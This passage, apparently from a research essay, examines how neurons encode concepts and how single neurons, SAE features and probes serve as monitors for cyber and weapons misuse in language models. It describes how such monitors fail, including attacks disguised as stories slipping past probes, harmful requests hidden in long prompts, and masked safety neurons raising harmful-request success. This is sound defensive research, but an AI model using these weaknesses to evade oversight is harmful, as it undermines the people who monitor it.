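B wins when 0.5 is greater than both x and −x, so when x is between −0.5 and 0.5. A wins below that range, and C wins above it. Each label has its own range because comparing the scores is a nonlinear step, even though every score is a straight line and no neuron detects a range.

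The same thing happens with more labels. If each label's score has the form wx + b, the label with the largest weight w has the highest score when x is high enough, and the one with the smallest weight has the highest score when x is low enough. The others can have the highest score in between, in order of their weights, each in no more than one range. In principle, fourteen labels could divide up a single coordinate this way. A language model compares scores the same way when it picks its most likely next token.

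Separate ranges just before the output, where Haider and colleagues made most of their measurements, are therefore compatible with a very simple readout. The middle range in the example is also less meaningful than it looks. B's score is 0.5 at every activation, so an activation of 0 adds nothing to it. B wins there because the evidence for A and C is weak.

### What erasing a range proves

Suppose that texts labelled A, B and C have activations near −2, 0 and 2, and a researcher tries to erase C. One method sets the coordinate to zero on every text, and another does so only when its value falls in C's range.

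| Label of the text | Activation | Answer before the edit | Answer with the whole coordinate zeroed | Answer with only C's range zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | A | B | A |
| B | 0 | B | B | B |
| C | 2 | C | B | B |

Both methods erase C, but only range masking spares A. This would be a perfect result for range masking in the NeuronLens experiments, even though the imagined network reads the coordinate along a straight line. Both methods would also fail to erase B, because B's values are already close to zero, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the coordinate has nothing to do with B.

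Range masking also has a built-in advantage, which can be large, because it alters fewer values. If another label is two standard deviations away from the target on each of the roughly 920 coordinates masked in Llama, range masking zeroes only about 640 values and leaves 280 intact. The model therefore has more information to use, whether or not it treats the ranges differently.

This makes one of the more striking NeuronLens results hard to interpret. When Haider and colleagues masked whole coordinates in GPT-2, accuracy fell steeply once they passed 50 percent of the coordinates, but range masking caused only a smooth decline all the way to 100 percent. They attribute the difference partly to the large number of polysemantic neurons. But zeroing every coordinate gives the output layer the same input for every text, so accuracy had to collapse. Range masking leaves every value outside the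 target's ranges in place, even when applied to every coordinate.

The results from GPT-2's earlier layers also suggest that range masking can do less damage without being more selective. With 20 percent of the coordinates masked at layer 6, switching from whole coordinates to ranges reduced the average loss on the target emotion from 0.69 to 0.38, and on the other emotions from 0.77 to 0.38. At layer 2, the target's loss fell from 0.68 to 0.15 and the others' from 0.53 to 0.09. The labels' distributions have hardly begun to separate at these depths, at least on AG-News, so distinct ranges probably don't explain the reductions. It isn't clear what does. Complete overlap wouldn't explain them either, because each range would then contain nearly all the values, and the two methods should have done about the same damage.

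Zero may also be an unusual value for a coordinate, which could make any masking look destructive. In another experiment, Haider and colleagues replaced values with the coordinate's average on Wikipedia text, and the advantage of editing only ranges shrank. On AG-News, Llama's other labels lost 0.38 on average when the edit covered whole coordinates and 0.33 when it covered only ranges. On Emotions, the losses were 0.67 and 0.62. As with Gemma, perplexity still differed widely. On AG-News, it rose by more than 20 points when whole coordinates were replaced and by less than 0.5 when only ranges were.

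Two controls would make the erasure results much more informative. The first is to count how many values range masking would zero for each text, then zero that many of the chosen coordinates at random. If this harmed the other labels no more than range masking does, the benefit of range masking would come from how many values it spares. If it harmed them more, it would matter which values range masking spares.

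The second control is to change a single value and hold everything else fixed. Suppose a coordinate averages 10 on sports stories and 14 on business stories. The researcher would take a sports story with a value of 10 and test two separate edits, one raising the value to 14 and the other lowering it to 6. If the network reads the coordinate along a straight line, the two edits should change the gap between the business and sports scores by equal amounts in opposite directions, whereas if 14 has a special meaning, the changes should not match in this way. The experiment would have to target earlier layers, because just before GPT-2's output only a rescaling step and a linear layer remain, which makes equal and opposite changes almost certain.

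Haider and colleagues describe neither control. Replacing values with a Wikipedia average comes closest to the second, but it changes many coordinates at once and sets each to a general average instead of moving it into another label's range. The nonlinear effects that Ernst et al. found when they changed single neurons would support the range view if they appeared where one concept's range ends and another's begins.

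### Masking weak activations in an image network

La Rosa and colleagues ran a related test on ResNet18. They masked each of five activation ranges separately and found that masking the lowest changed only somewhat fewer predictions than masking any of the others. They reason that masking a range the network did not use would never change a prediction, and they conclude that the full spectrum of activations affects its decisions.

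But they don't report how many values each mask altered, so the masks' similar effects don't mean that weak and strong activations are equally important. Masking the top 0.5 percent of activations changed 12.9 percent of predictions, as many as masking the whole second-lowest range. Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, so a single weak activation probably matters much less than a single strong one.

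ResNet18's design also limits what weak activations in its last convolutional layer can mean. The network averages each channel over all positions in the picture and passes only the averages to the output layer. One position with an activation of 6 adds as much to the average as six positions with an activation of 1. The output layer receives the same average either way, so weak activations can't have a separate meaning there. They affect the prediction by adding to a total, as they would under the superposition view.

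### Recurrent networks that store order by size

The clearest evidence that a network can use strength to distinguish between items comes from a much simpler task. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained recurrent networks to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores all the information it retains in a single list of numbers, called the state. These networks had to read the whole sequence before repeating it, so the state had to contain every token and its position.

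An obvious solution is to give each position its own set of directions in the state. Csordás and colleagues tested for this by training a method to find those directions. They then replaced the part of the state along one position's directions with the corresponding part from another sequence, and checked whether the network repeated the original sequence with only that token changed. They also tried a version in which each set of directions held a pair of neighbouring tokens.

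Both versions worked in large networks but failed in the two smallest, even though those two repeated 95 and 97 percent of sequences perfectly. The researchers found a possible explanation in the networks' gates, which control how much of each new token enters the state. In a large network, the gates for different numbers in the state closed sharply at different times. In a small one, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before.

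A single number is enough to show how this can store a sequence. Suppose there are two tokens, +1 and −1, and each position has 0.4 times the scale of the one before. The sequence +1, −1, −1 gives

1 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.44

The first token must be +1, because the total is positive and the later tokens contribute too little to outweigh the first. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.56, so the second token is −1. Adding 0.4 back leaves −0.16, so the third is also −1. All eight possible three-token sequences give different totals, so the exact total identifies the sequence.

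Even in this code, one piece of information can have more than one range. The second token is −1 when the total is between 0.44 and 0.76 or between −1.56 and −1.24, so you have to know the first token before you can read the second.

The real networks use patterns across the whole state instead of plus and minus signs. Each token has its own pattern, and the pattern's size indicates the token's position. The network outputs the token with the largest pattern, receives that token back as its next input, and removes its pattern from the state, which leaves the next token's pattern as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations because the network peels off one layer at a time.

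To test the idea, they learned a pattern E for every token and a scale s for every position j, then replaced one token with another by editing the state h:

new h = h + s_j · (E_new − E_old)

The scale could differ between the numbers in the state. The table gives the percentage of edits that produced the intended sequence.

| Numbers in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
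| Linear edit, one token per part | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Linear edit, pairs of tokens | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Edit by scale | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

When the researchers held fixed the terms that let the scale vary freely with position, success fell to 21 percent. This control keeps the form of the edit and removes only the feature that is supposed to matter. The erasure experiments lack a control of this kind.

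They also checked that the linear method wasn't too weak for small networks. They trained other networks that didn't receive their own output back as input, and so couldn't peel off tokens in the same way. In those with 64 numbers in the state, the linear edit for pairs worked 95 percent of the time and the edit by scale 41 percent. The linear method therefore failed on the original small networks because of how they store the sequence.

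Results from probes supported the same conclusion. In the original networks of size 64, a linear probe that read the whole sequence at once had an accuracy of about 1 percent, and a small nonlinear network reached 4 percent. A probe that removed one token at a time reached 97 percent.

A successful edit by strength is not enough to show that the network itself encodes information by strength. Editing by scale worked more than 90 percent of the time in the large networks, even though they had separate directions for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the learned scales can imitate the order in which a large network's gates close. The evidence from the small networks is convincing because the linear alternatives failed there. Range masking in language models would need a similar comparison.

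Only the small networks depend on scale, probably because they lack space. Giving every symbol a separate direction at every position would take 30 × 9 = 270 directions, far too many to keep cleanly apart with 64 numbers. With an onion code, the network needs only 30 directions at different scales. Language models also have many more features than coordinates, and Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise there, but they didn't test this. They add that such codes work well for memories that a network reads out in order but poorly for information it needs to look up at any time.

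Csordás and colleagues show that networks can use strength as a code, but not that they sort unrelated concepts by strength within a single neuron, as the range view requires. The strength in their result is the size of a whole pattern, not the activation of one neuron. Suppose one token's pattern has a value of 0.2 at some coordinate and another's has a value of 0.5. The first token at a scale of 1 and the second at a scale of 0.4 both contribute 0.2 there, so they can't be distinguished by that coordinate alone. The network can still distinguish them because the two patterns differ at other coordinates. Strength also separates the tokens by their order, which runs naturally from first to last, while their identities depend on direction.

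### Adding a rotation to the code

Random sequences are an artificial test because, in language, some tokens follow others much more often. Momeni, Fried and colleagues looked for the same code in a recurrent network trained to repeat 30,000 English words (*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, October 2026). The network receives each word as a series of phonemes, the speech sounds whose order distinguishes "gum" from "mug".

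They measured how much each phoneme changed the network's state. The change was largest for the first phoneme and shrank with position, as the onion account predicts. But the account also predicts that a phoneme's pattern will point in the same direction wherever the phoneme occurs in a word. In this network, a phoneme's patterns were similar at neighbouring positions but almost unrelated at distant ones.

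Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral code, in which a phoneme's pattern shrinks and rotates as its position advances. They tested it by replacing one phoneme in the network's state and checking whether the network produced exactly the intended word. The table gives the percentage of successful edits.

| Type of edit | Result should be an invented word | Result should be a real word |
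|---|---|---|
| Separate directions, one position each | 0 | 10 |
| Separate directions, pairs of positions | 17 | 23 |
| Scale only (onion) | 63 | 90 |
| Scale and rotation (spiral) | 72 | 93 |

The spiral's advantage came mostly from the fourth phoneme onwards, where the scales are so small that they differ little from one position to the next. The rotation provides a second way to tell these positions apart. The spiral formula also has fewer adjustable numbers than the onion formula, so greater flexibility doesn't explain its advantage.

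Momeni and colleagues found that adding rotation to a scale that could only shrink raised success from 64 to 72 percent, but adding it to the original onion formula lowered success from 65 to 62 percent. They conclude that rotation helps only when combined with steady decay. But the extended onion formula could have matched the original with its rotation set to zero, so the drop may mean that the formula became harder to fit or fitted its training examples too closely, rather than revealing anything about the network.

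Edits also succeeded more often when the new word sounded like English. When the researchers excluded words with three-phoneme combinations absent from the training words, success with the spiral rose from 72 to 87 percent. A phoneme's representation apparently depends on which phonemes usually surround it, so neither scale nor rotation fully describes the code. All these results come from one trained network with 128 units.

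Momeni and colleagues then looked for the code in the human brain. They analysed recordings from 59 electrodes implanted over the superior temporal gyrus, an area that processes speech, in patients with epilepsy who were listening to short sentences. As in the network, the combined response changed less from one phoneme to the next later in the word (correlation −0.38). Later phonemes are usually easier to predict, and predictable sounds produce weaker responses, but the decline remained when the researchers compared phonemes of similar predictability.

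The direction of the change differed between consonants and vowels, which fits the idea that direction represents identity. The recordings contained too few repetitions of each phoneme at different positions to test for rotation. They also can't show that the brain uses response size to track order, because a response that fades after the start of each word would produce the same decline even if no later area used it.

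## What this means for watching neurons for signs of dangerous capabilities

A company that offers a language model may want to know when someone is using it to plan a cyberattack or build a weapon. Having a second model read every conversation is expensive. Checking some of the activations the first model has already computed takes very little extra computation. The simplest monitor of this kind would track a single neuron.

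### Building a monitor from one neuron

An engineer could build it in four steps:

1. Run the model on dangerous requests and on ordinary text, and choose an MLP neuron whose activation differs between them.
2. Collect the texts that activate the neuron most, and give it a label that fits them, such as "malware".
3. Set a threshold that ordinary text rarely exceeds.
4. Raise an alarm whenever the activation at any token exceeds the threshold.

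Examples of dangerous requests are scarce, which makes the first step unreliable. Suppose the engineer has only three examples and looks for neurons on which all three rank in the top 5 percent of activations. An unrelated neuron passes this test with a probability of 0.05³, or one in 8,000. A model with 400,000 MLP neurons would have about 50 that pass by chance.

Even if the neuron responds to the dangerous concept, monitoring would fail differently under each of the four views. On the range view, a harmless concept may occupy the range above the dangerous one. The label then names the harmless concept, and the threshold excludes the dangerous one. Raising the alarm only within the dangerous concept's range would fix this. On the degree view, a high threshold catches the most blatant cases but misses milder ones, such as the vague opening questions of someone who later asks for malware.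 A lower threshold would catch those, but it would also flag questions from students on a security course.

On the superposition view, several harmless features can add up to the same activation as the dangerous one, and a feature with a negative weight can cancel out the dangerous feature's effect on the neuron. Moving the threshold or choosing a range can't fix either problem. On the population view, one neuron is unlikely to be enough, because most of the information about the concept lies in other neurons.

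### A worked example

Suppose the model processes a million tokens. The dangerous concept is present at 100 of them, where the neuron's activation has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A harmless concept is present at 10,000 others, where the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is again 1. The neuron is inactive at the rest.

The first error is in the neuron's label. About 228 tokens have activations above 6, and there is only a 0.3 percent chance that any of them is dangerous. Someone who read the top 200 examples would therefore name the neuron after the harmless concept and see no reason to monitor it.

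If the engineer uses the neuron anyway, the results depend heavily on which activations raise the alarm.

| Activations that raise an alarm | Dangerous tokens caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | 16 | about 8,400 | 0.2% |
| Above 1 | 84 | about 9,990 | 0.8% |
| From 1 to 3 | 68 | about 1,570 | 4% |
| From 0 to 1 | 14 | 13 | 51% |

Flagging activations from 1 to 3 works far better than using the high threshold, as the range view predicts. But only one alarm in 24 is correct, because the harmless concept is 100 times as common as the dangerous one. Even near 2, the dangerous concept's mean activation, about 93 percent of the active tokens are harmless. Alarms are most often correct for activations between 0 and 1, well below that mean, but this range misses most of the dangerous tokens.

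The example also assumes, optimistically, that the neuron is silent on the other 989,900 tokens. If just 1 percent of them had activations between 1 and 3, they would add about 9,900 false alarms.

Reading more neurons would help much more than choosing a better range. If the engineer averaged nine neurons with these distributions and independent noise, the separation (d′) would rise from 2 to 6. A cut-off halfway between the means would then catch nearly all the dangerous tokens and raise 13 or 14 false alarms. The noise in real neurons is partly correlated, so the gain would be smaller.

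### Describing a neuron at every strength

A better description would at least warn the engineer that the neuron has two uses, but automated methods often favour the strongest activations.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to describe SAE features. The model proposes several descriptions of a feature, and a second model writes texts to match each one. A description's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces, and training teaches the first model to prefer high-scoring descriptions. On one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the trained model's descriptions scored 46 on a test of whether texts written from a description activate the feature, compared with 40 for descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21 for the default descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public database of features.

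This reward has a drawback for monitoring. If the neuron in the worked example were an SAE feature, texts about the dangerous concept would typically activate it at around 2, and texts about the harmless one at around 4. A correct description of the dangerous use would score lower than a description of the harmless use, and might even be used in training as an example of a bad description.

Sampling from each range of activation strength would make the dangerous use easier to find. If a researcher read 20 of the example's 10,100 active tokens at random, they would have an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one dangerous token. If they read 20 with activations between 0 and 1, about ten should be dangerous. La Rosa and colleagues sample this way to label five ranges. A researcher could then use Zhang and Wang's ranking test to check whether the description predicts which texts activate the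 unit weakly and which strongly. In a real network, however, many of the weakest activations fit no label, so a rare concept among them would be much harder to spot.

A complete description still wouldn't reduce the false alarms. The engineer would know that an activation of 2 is ambiguous, but not which of the two concepts had produced it.

### Safety neurons

The strongest case for watching individual neurons comes from research on "safety neurons", MLP neurons that help a model refuse harmful requests. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identifies them by finding neurons involved in processing harmful requests and excluding those that are also active on ordinary text. Masking the remaining neurons in Qwen3-8B raised the success rate of harmful requests by an average of 25.85 percent across languages, while masking random neurons had a negligible effect. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron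 Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast in models that process both images and text.

So a small set of neurons can strongly affect refusal. But masking measures how a neuron affects the model's answer, while a monitor depends on how reliably the neuron's activation distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The selection method also removes neurons that are active on ordinary text. That would include any neuron that represents a harmless concept at one strength and a dangerous one at another, which is the kind that matters most to the range view.

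*Perturbation Probing* (2026) gives some evidence about activation strength. It ranks the safety neurons of Qwen3-4B by importance, and the top 20 are all in the last fifth of the layers. The top neuron for harmful requests in general is outside the top 500 for prompts about suicide. The top neuron for suicide prompts ranks 11th for harmful requests in general, and its activation changed by 12.3 in the general test and by 25.1 on suicide prompts.

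Those two averages don't show how much the distributions overlap, so a threshold between them may not separate suicide prompts from other harmful requests. The topics are also related, so the difference fits the degree view as well as the range view. Disabling the top 50 safety neurons changed the wording of the model's responses but didn't make it produce harmful content. Its safe behaviour apparently didn't depend on those neurons alone, which is what the population view would predict.

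*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) identifies safety neurons by how far their contributions to the residual stream point along a "refusal direction". It also argues that an MLP neuron can't itself detect which word of a request is harmful, because it processes one token position at a time and can't compare tokens. The neuron can only transform and stabilise a safety signal already in the residual stream.

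A monitor could still use such a neuron, since it doesn't matter where the signal was first computed. But if the signal is available as a direction in the residual stream, a probe can read it there without also picking up the other features that affect the neuron. Neurons that drive refusal may also stay inactive when the model fails to detect that a request is harmful, which is when a monitor would be most useful.

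### Probes and SAE features

A linear probe doesn't depend on finding one neuron that matches the concept, but it needs labelled examples, and its weights are hard to interpret. A possible compromise is an SAE probe, which is a linear probe trained on the SAE features that differ most between the two classes of examples. This makes it easier to see what the probe relies on.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task they picked the method with the best validation score, and tested whether having SAE probes among the options improved results. With plenty of balanced training data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and including SAE probes made results slightly worse on average. SAE probes also brought no consistent gain when examples were few, unbalanced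 or mislabelled. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They trained probes on a version of GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers and the sentiment of film reviews. SAE probes outperformed probes on the raw activations. One difference is that they took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the passage, while Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues used several tokens, SAE probes looked promising at first, but improved versions of the ordinary methods performed just as well.

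Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* also conflicts with the negative result on unfamiliar text. It reports that SAE probes for detecting personal data generalised from artificial examples to real ones much better than other probes. But Goodfire sells this kind of technology, and personal data such as phone numbers may be much easier to recognise than a dangerous intention.

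SAE probes usually combine many features. Kantamneni and colleagues used 16 or 128, and Tillman and Mossing found that about 1,000 worked best. A single feature may not be enough. In the physics paper *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in the model's direction estimates with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single SAE feature passed the validation tests for this task.

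None of these comparisons includes single neurons, but Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger in which neurons disentangled geographical facts better than SAE features did. Replacing neurons with SAE features therefore isn't always an improvement.

### Learning from a handful of dangerous examples

Probes are limited by the same shortage of examples as the single-neuron monitor. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how well probes detect spam e-mails and dishonest answers when given one to ten examples of the target concept.

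Adding many examples without the concept helped, even though it made the training data very unbalanced. Training with 1,750 ordinary e-mails raised the AUROC of the five best spam probes by an average of 0.045 compared with training on equal numbers of each class. For dishonesty, using 340 honest answers raised it by 0.055. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless texts, the probes caught 9.3 percentage points more of the spam and 3.4 points more of the dishonest answers.

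Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam examples. Doubling the number this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but increasing it tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse. They suspect that the probes began to learn the language model's writing style.

This is encouraging for monitoring rare behaviour, since ordinary text is plentiful. But spam is a simple concept for a modern language model. With the unbalanced training, probes trained on e-mails also caught a slightly smaller share of spam text messages.

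### When a high threshold works

A high threshold fails in the worked example because a harmless concept produces stronger activations than the dangerous one. This failure is less likely if the monitor uses a direction trained for the dangerous concept.

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, studied such directions for concepts in images and text. Most tokens that carried a concept had activations similar to those of unrelated tokens. Even at the best layers, only about 40 percent of the tokens that carried a concept had higher activations than 98 percent of unrelated tokens. However, most texts and images with the concept had at least a few tokens with extremely high activations.

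A detector that used only these extreme values was more accurate than the alternatives. On a set of everyday photographs, it had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for asking the model directly. (F1 combines the share of cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Including activations weaker than the concept's strongest 5 to 10 percent made detection worse.

A high threshold therefore suits a monitor that only has to detect whether a concept appears somewhere in a text, though such a monitor would still miss most of the tokens that carry the concept. Longer texts require a higher threshold. A monitor that wrongly flagged only one token in a million would raise a false alarm on about 59 percent of harmless 900,000-token prompts.

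### How well probes detect misuse in practice

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Long prompts were a major problem. They trained the probes on short prompts, then tested some of the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly harmless computer code. The table shows some of their results. The last row is for a language model that reads the text instead of the activations.

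| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Nonlinear probe with ten-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

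Averaging over the whole prompt hides a short harmful request. Taking the highest moving average finds it, but produces many more false alarms on long harmless prompts. The third probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, scores each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest score. It builds on a probe for high-stakes conversations from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (Arrrlex, williambankes and colleagues, 2025). The selected probe used less than a ten-thousandth as much compute as the language model, but missed 42 percent of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

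Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, using two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. It sent 8 percent of prompts to the language model and made fewer errors than either method alone, although the difference was uncertain. The system treats middle scores differently only because they are ambiguous, not because they indicate a different concept.

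Anthropic uses a similar arrangement for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an early study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2 percent of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then trained a linear probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. They set its threshold to refuse 0.1 percent of a public collection of chatbot conversations. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to obtain dangerous information, roughly 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded, and probes that read fewer layers did worse.

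The probe's scores were smoothed over neighbouring tokens, because otherwise one token with a misleadingly high activation could flag an entire conversation. A single-neuron monitor that raises an alarm whenever the neuron's activation on any token exceeds a threshold lacks this protection.

In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. The probe therefore escalated about 110 exchanges for every one the system flagged. That rate is acceptable for a first check, but the probe would wrongly refuse far too many requests if it were used by itself.

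Some newer probes also use information from earlier in a conversation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. At each token, it reads all 5,120 residual-stream coordinates at one layer and updates a running summary. The researchers divided conversations into chunks, such as a single request or action, and labelled each harmful or harmless. The probe caught 93.1 percent of harmful chunks and wrongly flagged 10.8 percent of harmless ones. A nonlinear probe without memory caught 83.3 percent and wrongly flagged 8.7 percent.

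The probe also flagged 5.4 percent of the entirely harmless conversations in the test set, many of which were deliberately difficult. If one conversation in a thousand were harmful, it would flag about 54 harmless conversations for each harmful one. On a separate set of ordinary coding sessions, it flagged 0.56 percent. At that rate, it would flag five or six harmless conversations for each harmful one.

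Alfano and colleagues compare their design with six others, including probes from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. All seven combine many activations instead of monitoring a single neuron.

### A capability is different from its use

These monitors detect what a model is processing now, while a capability is something the model could do if asked. A model that can write malware still has that capability while it translates a recipe, even though a perfect malware detector would not fire. If the detector doesn't fire for a million tokens, malware may not have come up.

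Strong activation is also poor evidence of a capability, since a model may recognise a text about nerve agents without knowing how to make them. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to deception, power-seeking, biological weapons and security flaws in code. They caution against reading too much into the existence of these features, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Some features respond both to examples of a concept and to abstract discussion of it, for instance to insecure code and to descriptions of security flaws. You can't tell from the activation alone whether the model is writing insecure code or explaining how to fix it.

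Careful choice of training examples can make a probe more specific. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested honesty using only questions that the model had answered correctly when asked neutrally. They then trained the probe on the model's answers to prompts that pressured it to say something false. The probe therefore couldn't succeed by detecting questions the model was unable to answer.

Similarly, Alfano and colleagues labelled requests separately from the model's replies, so that a refusal would count as harmless even after a harmful request. Probes trained on these labels located harm much better than probes trained with one label per conversation. But the final probe still flagged 21 percent of harmless chunks in conversations that contained harm elsewhere, compared with 0.8 percent of chunks in entirely harmless conversations. Some of those alarms were probably correct, since many of the flagged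 chunks looked harmful when the researchers read them. The others suggest that the probe partly detects what a conversation is about, even when the model's reply is harmless.

Even a probe that made no such mistakes would detect a capability only when the model used it. To find out whether a model can write working malware, testers have to ask it to write some and check whether it works.
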